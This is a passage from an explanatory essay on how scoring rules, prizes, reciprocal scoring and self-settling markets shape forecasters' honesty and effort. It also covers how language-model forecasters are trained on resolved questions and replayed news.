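|---|---|---|---|
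| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely does best by saying 70% if the organiser penalises the squared distance between forecast and outcome. If the organiser used the plain distance, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 from saying 70% and only 0.30 from saying 100%.

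Forecasters gain little from honesty on any one question, though. If the true chance is 70%, someone who says 70% beats someone who says 60% by an average of 0.01, and luck affects the score on each question by much more. The difference reaches two standard errors after about 340 independent questions, so an organiser who resolved 20 a year would need 17 years to tell these two forecasters apart.

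### Prizes for the top few

A proper score encourages honesty only if the forecaster's pay rises steadily with the score. Many contests instead give prizes only to the few best scorers, so a forecaster may do better by gambling than by forecasting honestly.

Suppose 100 people forecast ten unrelated events, each with a 70% chance, and the best total score wins the only prize. If everyone honestly says 70%, they all tie and each has a 1% chance of the prize. If one forecaster instead says 100% every time, their expected total is worse (3.0 instead of 2.1, where lower is better), but their chance of winning rises to 15%, because they beat the other 99 whenever at least nine of the events happen. Real forecasters disagree with each other, so the advantage would usually be smaller, but the contest still rewards being far ahead occasionally rather than being right on average.

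With 100 questions, a forecaster who said 100% every time would win less than once in 1,000 contests, and only much smaller exaggerations would improve the chance of winning. Forecasters are therefore most tempted to exaggerate when few questions have resolved, as in a tournament about the distant future.

An organiser could pay everyone according to their own score. An organiser with only one prize could raffle it, giving each of n forecasters a chance of

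(1 + own score − average score of the others) / n

where a score is now 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. The chance of winning rises in a straight line with the forecaster's own score, which makes honesty the best policy again. But the reward for good work is then small. With 100 forecasters and a $10,000 prize, improving a score by 0.01 is worth $1, and even a perfect forecaster can't have more than a 2% chance of winning.

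### Paying before the answer arrives

If a forecaster discounts money by 5% a year, a $100 prize is worth $61 to them today if it is ten years away and $23 if it is 30 years away. Doubt about whether the organiser will still exist lowers these values further. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of asking how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, a question for which no forecaster can expect to collect a prize.

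Karger and colleagues propose paying forecasters now for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The organiser recruits people with strong track records and divides them into two groups that can't see each other's work. Each forecaster's prize depends on how close their forecast is to the other group's median. The organiser can pay everyone as soon as both groups finish.

This consensus scoring could encourage the same conformity as Rating Impact on Community Notes. Karger and colleagues argue that it need not if forecasters expect the other group to be skilled and hard-working, because a forecaster's best guess at what such people will conclude is their own best guess at the truth. In their model, as in Alimohammadi and colleagues' model of Community Notes, a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize reports a weighted average of their own estimate and the forecast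 they expect from the others.

Karger and colleagues assume that forecasters start with no shared expectations and that each sees one unbiased piece of evidence. Under these assumptions, a forecaster's own estimate is the same as the one they expect from the other group, so they report honestly however the two are weighted. If a forecaster's research points to 500 million pandemic deaths but they expect the other group to say 300 million, equal weights lead them to report 400 million.

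A prize for giving matching forecasts doesn't guarantee effort. Karger and colleagues describe three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win only if they all give the same number. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, but they could also all do a quick web search and say 100 million, or do nothing and say zero. In each case, none of them would gain by changing only their own answer. The two low-effort outcomes are no longer stable if everyone knows that at least one person will always do the work, and everyone who does the work expects to arrive at the same answer.

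Forecasters also have a reason to ignore what only they know. Someone who has read an important article in a rarely translated language has an incentive to leave it out if the other group won't find it. To reduce this problem, Karger and colleagues suggest large groups whose members share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But if each has a 1% chance, they all miss it 61% of the time, so large groups help less with rare expertise. Two friends in different groups could also agree on their answers beforehand, so Karger and colleagues recommend keeping the groups' members anonymous.

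### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked people recruited on Prolific to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, each with five $100 prizes. In the first group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the actual results. In the second, they went to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, people who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments. In the control group, the researchers drew the winners at random. After exclusions, 1,284 participants remained.

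The table shows error in standard deviations from the control group's mean, so lower is better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very poor forecasters raised its mean.

| Group | Median error | Median time | Median sources per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored on results | −0.53 | 41 minutes | 1.50 |
| Scored against the panel | −0.52 | 44 minutes | 1.35 |
| Random prizes | −0.34 | 37 minutes | 1.00 |

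Participants scored against the panel did about as well as those scored on results (p = 0.40) and better than the control group (p = 0.001). A prize worth about $1 per person on average therefore improved accuracy whether it depended on the panel or on results.

On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person thought possible, those scored on results did slightly better (p = 0.03). But this measure penalises people for honestly reporting their uncertainty. Karger and colleagues asked for five percentiles of each quantity and added up their squared distances from the result. If a day reaches 75 degrees, someone who gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 gets a total error of 1,125, whereas someone who writes 80 five times gets 125.

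*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the experiment didn't really test reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted the forecasts of an expert panel rather than each other's, and the experts competed for a prize based on actual results. The panel therefore had a direct reason to be accurate, which it wouldn't have on a question about the next century. The prizes also went to the top five in each group, which can reward risk-taking. And because every question resolved within four weeks, the experiment couldn't show how much a ten-year wait would reduce effort, or how much of the lost effort reciprocal scoring would restore.

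For their second test, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters in the summer of 2020. The teams spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how many would die if the government immediately introduced each of 13 policies. Nobody can observe most of these outcomes, since the government either introduces a policy or doesn't. Each forecaster's prize shrank with the squared distance between their estimate and the other team's median, so this test didn't reserve prizes for the top few.

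The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. They predicted that combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives, over 40,000 that year. Later research on other places supports some of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning only large gatherings. Several later studies found weaker effects from stay-at-home orders, though many of the orders they studied were less strict.

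The two teams' forecasts agreed but were too low. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The United States recorded nearly 379,000 in 2020 and nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The forecasters would still have scored well under reciprocal scoring, because it offered no extra reward for anticipating what both teams had missed.

The forecasters were chosen for their track records, but of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than what they believed, with an average difference of 15%. The other 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed.

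*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes supplementing ordinary scores on short-term questions with reciprocal scoring in tournaments about threats to humanity's survival, where accurate feedback comes slowly or never. Forecasters could also predict how their peers would judge the quality of an explanation or the value of a measure to reduce risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, has since run a tournament on existential risk with both subject experts and accurate forecasters. If the two groups in such a tournament disagree about the risk, paying everyone to predict the experts' answers will produce different results from paying them to predict the forecasters' answers.

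### Markets that settle without an outcome

A prediction market is another way to combine forecasts. Traders buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. Ordinary markets can't pay out until the outcome is known.

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a market that settles itself. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability. The organiser then uses the final forecast, r, in place of the truth and pays someone who moved the market from q₀ to q

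r × log(q/q₀) + (1 − r) × log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

A forecaster who raises the forecast from 50% to 70% gains 0.17 units if the market closes at 80% and loses 0.17 if it closes at 40%. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so forecasters who all give the same number make no money.

The final forecast is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because the last forecaster has seen the most information. But forecasters might try to mislead those who come later, or push the final forecast towards certainty, which pays more. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay the last k forecasters a flat fee rather than scoring them. Each scored forecaster then has at least k people forecasting after them, which limits their influence on the final forecast. If k is large enough, each forecaster does best by being honest when everyone else is honest. With k at 20 and an average of 100 scored forecasters,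 the market would close after each forecast with a probability of 1 in 120, and nobody would know in advance whether they were among the last 20.

The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, are indifferent to risk and start from the same beliefs. It also assumes that, given the true answer, each forecaster's information is independent of everyone else's. That assumption is doubtful when they all read the same newspapers, and 20 more forecasts may then add hardly any new information. Srinivasan and colleagues don't account for the effort that research takes, and they call for tests with real forecasters.

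*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) considers the idea promising but questions the assumption that everyone takes part only once. It also expects that such a market would be hard to open to everyone, because the final forecaster has so much power. Someone with several accounts could make an early forecast and then keep trading in its favour.

Other proposals use different substitutes for the outcome. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) suggests a play-money market that settles by a random draw, with the final price as the probability of "yes". Participants could share their evidence in a chat and later exchange winnings for real rewards. The argument that they would trade on the truth is not fully formal. If everyone expected the price to end at 90%, it could stay there whether or not the evidence supported it. In *Evidence Markets* (2026), participants can also submit evidence that helps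 distinguish between the possible answers, and the market settles on that evidence instead of the last forecast. This gives someone a reason to reveal the rarely translated article, provided others can check that it is genuine.

### Training an AI forecaster on resolved questions

AI forecasters can also avoid the wait by practising on questions that have already resolved. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model wrote out its reasoning and a probability, and received the negative Brier score as its reward. In a second round of experiments, they added 100,000 software-generated questions.

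They tested the results on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. Calibration error measures how far a forecaster's probabilities are from actual frequencies. It is zero when events happen as often as predicted, so that, for example, 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. ReMax and modified GRPO are two training algorithms.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
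| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven answers combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25. Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market, and made a small model score better than o1, a much larger model from 2024. Some of the lead over o1 may come from combining seven answers, since the modified GRPO model's lead was not statistically significant.

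Turtel and colleagues also simulated a bet of one share on every question. The ReMax model made $52 on stakes of $433, compared with $39 for o1. Nearly all of its profit came from questions that the market had priced between 40 and 60 cents. When traders were confident, the model did no better than chance against them. The simulation deducted one cent per trade for costs, but larger bets in a real market would also have moved the prices.

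### Learning from one result per question

Each question resolves only once, so the reward partly reflects luck. A perfect 70% forecast has a squared error of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Over thousands of questions the luck averages out, and the best forecast is still the honest probability. This works only if the training algorithm preserves the size of the rewards, which the standard version of GRPO, a common algorithm, doesn't do.

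Like ReviewGuard's training algorithm, GRPO divides the differences between the rewards for several answers to the same question by their standard deviation. In forecasting, this produces overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 92% chance, and half of the model's answers are 90% and half are 100%. If the event happens, 100% scores 0.01 better than 90%. If it doesn't, 100% scores 0.19 worse. On average, 90% scores better. But dividing by the standard deviation makes both gaps the same size, so 100% gains as much when the event happens as it loses when it doesn't, and the event happens 92% of the time. Training then favours 100%. In a simple case like this, it would favour the higher of two forecasts for any event with more than a 50% chance.

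After training with standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were 0–10% or 90–100%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. Modified GRPO, which leaves out the division, reduced this share to 7.9%. ReMax, which subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward, also avoids the division. However, the reasoning of the model trained with modified GRPO sometimes lapsed into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Turtel and colleagues added penalties that made this rarer but didn't eliminate it.

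A developer could keep the luck of single outcomes out of training by using prediction market prices as the target. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses prices as the best available approximation to the unknown true probability. A price of 70 cents is a steadier target than a result of 0 or 1, and it is available long before the question resolves. But a model that learned to match prices perfectly would also reproduce the errors in those prices.

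Open-ended questions need a different scoring rule, because a model could earn a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and assigning it 0% confidence. The prompt that *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses to test models removes this incentive. A model with confidence p receives a loss of (1 − p)² for a correct answer and 1 + p² for a wrong one. The model still does best by reporting its true confidence, but a deliberately wrong answer now brings a loss of at least 1, which is the highest expected loss for an honest forecaster.

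The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that a reward based on one result can also teach a model to rationalise outcomes. If an unlikely event happens, training reinforces whatever reasoning made it sound likely, even if that reasoning was poor. Outcome bias similarly affected the students' ratings of medical decisions in Baron and Hershey's study, but in training it directly affects how the model reasons.

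### What old questions bring with them

Using past questions removes the delay in learning outcomes. A model can work through years of events in days, but it can also see the answers by accident.

Information from the future can leak to a forecasting model if a search service gives a news article the wrong date. Turtel and colleagues used another language model to look for test questions whose headlines contained such information, and removed those questions. They also made sure every test forecast was dated after the last training question had resolved.

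Choosing only resolved questions causes a subtler leak. If a developer collects resolved questions in June, the dataset can include "Will the minister resign before the end of next year?" only if the minister has already resigned. A model that learns this pattern will do well on similar questions in the dataset but predict far too many resignations in real life. Turtel and colleagues kept such questions out of the test set by using only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They describe this precaution only for the test set, so the model may still have learned some false patterns from the training questions.

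The model also can't train on the same question repeatedly. Turtel and colleagues showed it each question once, in chronological order, because repeating questions led it to memorise the outcomes. Developers who need more training data have to find or generate new questions, and many easily generated ones are useless. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) instructs an AI agent to look for questions where more research should change the forecast, such as the result of a contested election rather than a coin toss.

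Old questions are also poor practice for finding information. Turtel and colleagues' model was given its headlines, so it never learned what to search for. *FutureWorld* (2026) addresses this by training agents on questions that are still open. The agents search the live web, make a forecast and receive their reward when the question resolves. The answer can't leak because it doesn't exist yet, but the developer again has to wait for it. That may be worthwhile for questions that resolve within days, but it isn't feasible for a question about 2050.

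Even a dataset without leaks describes past conditions, which may have changed. A forecaster trained on elections held before a change in the voting system, or on markets before a war, may learn patterns that no longer hold, and training it on more old questions would only make it more confident in those patterns.

### Weeks of news replayed

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) replays recent events in order and lets AI agents learn as the results come in. An agent works through several weeks of real news, market prices and social media posts on a simulated clock, and can see only what was public at each moment. All the events date from March 2026 or later, after the underlying models' training data ended.

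Jin and colleagues tested learning from results on two of their eight tasks. In the popularity task, the agent watches ten Reddit forums about AI for 30 days and tries to pick new posts that will have at least 50 comments one day after posting. It can make ten picks a day and earns more for early ones. In the breaking-news task, it follows eight Polymarket questions for four weeks and must warn of sudden price moves up to 24 hours beforehand. Scores range from 0 to 100 and combine the share of events the agent caught with the share of its picks or warnings that were right.

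The simpler learning method, outcome memory, gives the agent a daily note listing its past decisions, their results and statistics such as the number of false alarms. The note is added to the agent's instructions. The other method runs three copies of the agent at once. Each day it accepts only the decisions of the copy with the best record so far, and it drops weaker copies on days 2 and 7. Jin and colleagues tried both methods with two inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 luna and Qwen3.7-plus, and three ways of deciding when the agent wakes up. The table shows results averaged over the six combinations.

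| Method | Popularity score | Combinations improved | Breaking-news score | Combinations improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 35.4 | – | 13.1 | – |
| Outcome memory | 43.6 | 5 of 6 | 13.6 | 3 of 6 |
| Best of three copies | 42.1 | 6 of 6 | 12.9 | 3 of 6 |

Both methods helped with popularity, although scores varied so much between repeated runs that the difference between the methods means little. Running three copies was more dependable but cost about 1.6 times as much. It worked because agents tended to choose a routine at the start and keep to it. One Qwen agent that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5, while another that woke every six hours scored 38. With several results arriving every day, a bad routine soon became obvious. An agent given a note about past failures didn't always change its routine, but dropping the agent got rid of the bad routine.

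Neither method helped much with breaking news. Each four-week run had only 25 to 33 sudden price moves across eight questions, and a move after an employment report may provide no information about one after a military strike. Agents also didn't show the same early, lasting failures on this task, so selection had less to remove.

Jin and colleagues didn't test either method on the task closest to a forecasting tournament, in which agents maintained probabilities for 60 Polymarket questions over a month. That task did show that checking more often can make forecasts worse. GPT-5.6 terra scored 34.2 when it wrote its own program for deciding when to wake and −5.4 on a fixed schedule, where 100 is perfect and 0 is the score for always forecasting the average frequency of "yes". Agents on the fixed schedule woke most often and kept moving their forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

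In the most ambitious attempt to learn from results, a second AI system read the agent's record and the price moves so far, then rewrote the agent's program, every three days of the breaking-news task. When the stronger GPT-5.6 sol did the rewriting, the average score rose from 11.2 to 13.3, but with only three runs the gain could easily be chance, and the cost was too high for the normal budget. Sol's version kept a language model checking each warning and adjusted how confident the agent had to be to issue one. When GPT-5.6 luna did the rewriting, the score fell to 7.3, and this version did more harm than any other attempt. Luna had replaced the agent's judgement with fixed rules, including a list of 45 words that could justify a warning and 47 headline patterns copied from price moves it had already seen, and the next three days' news seldom matched them.
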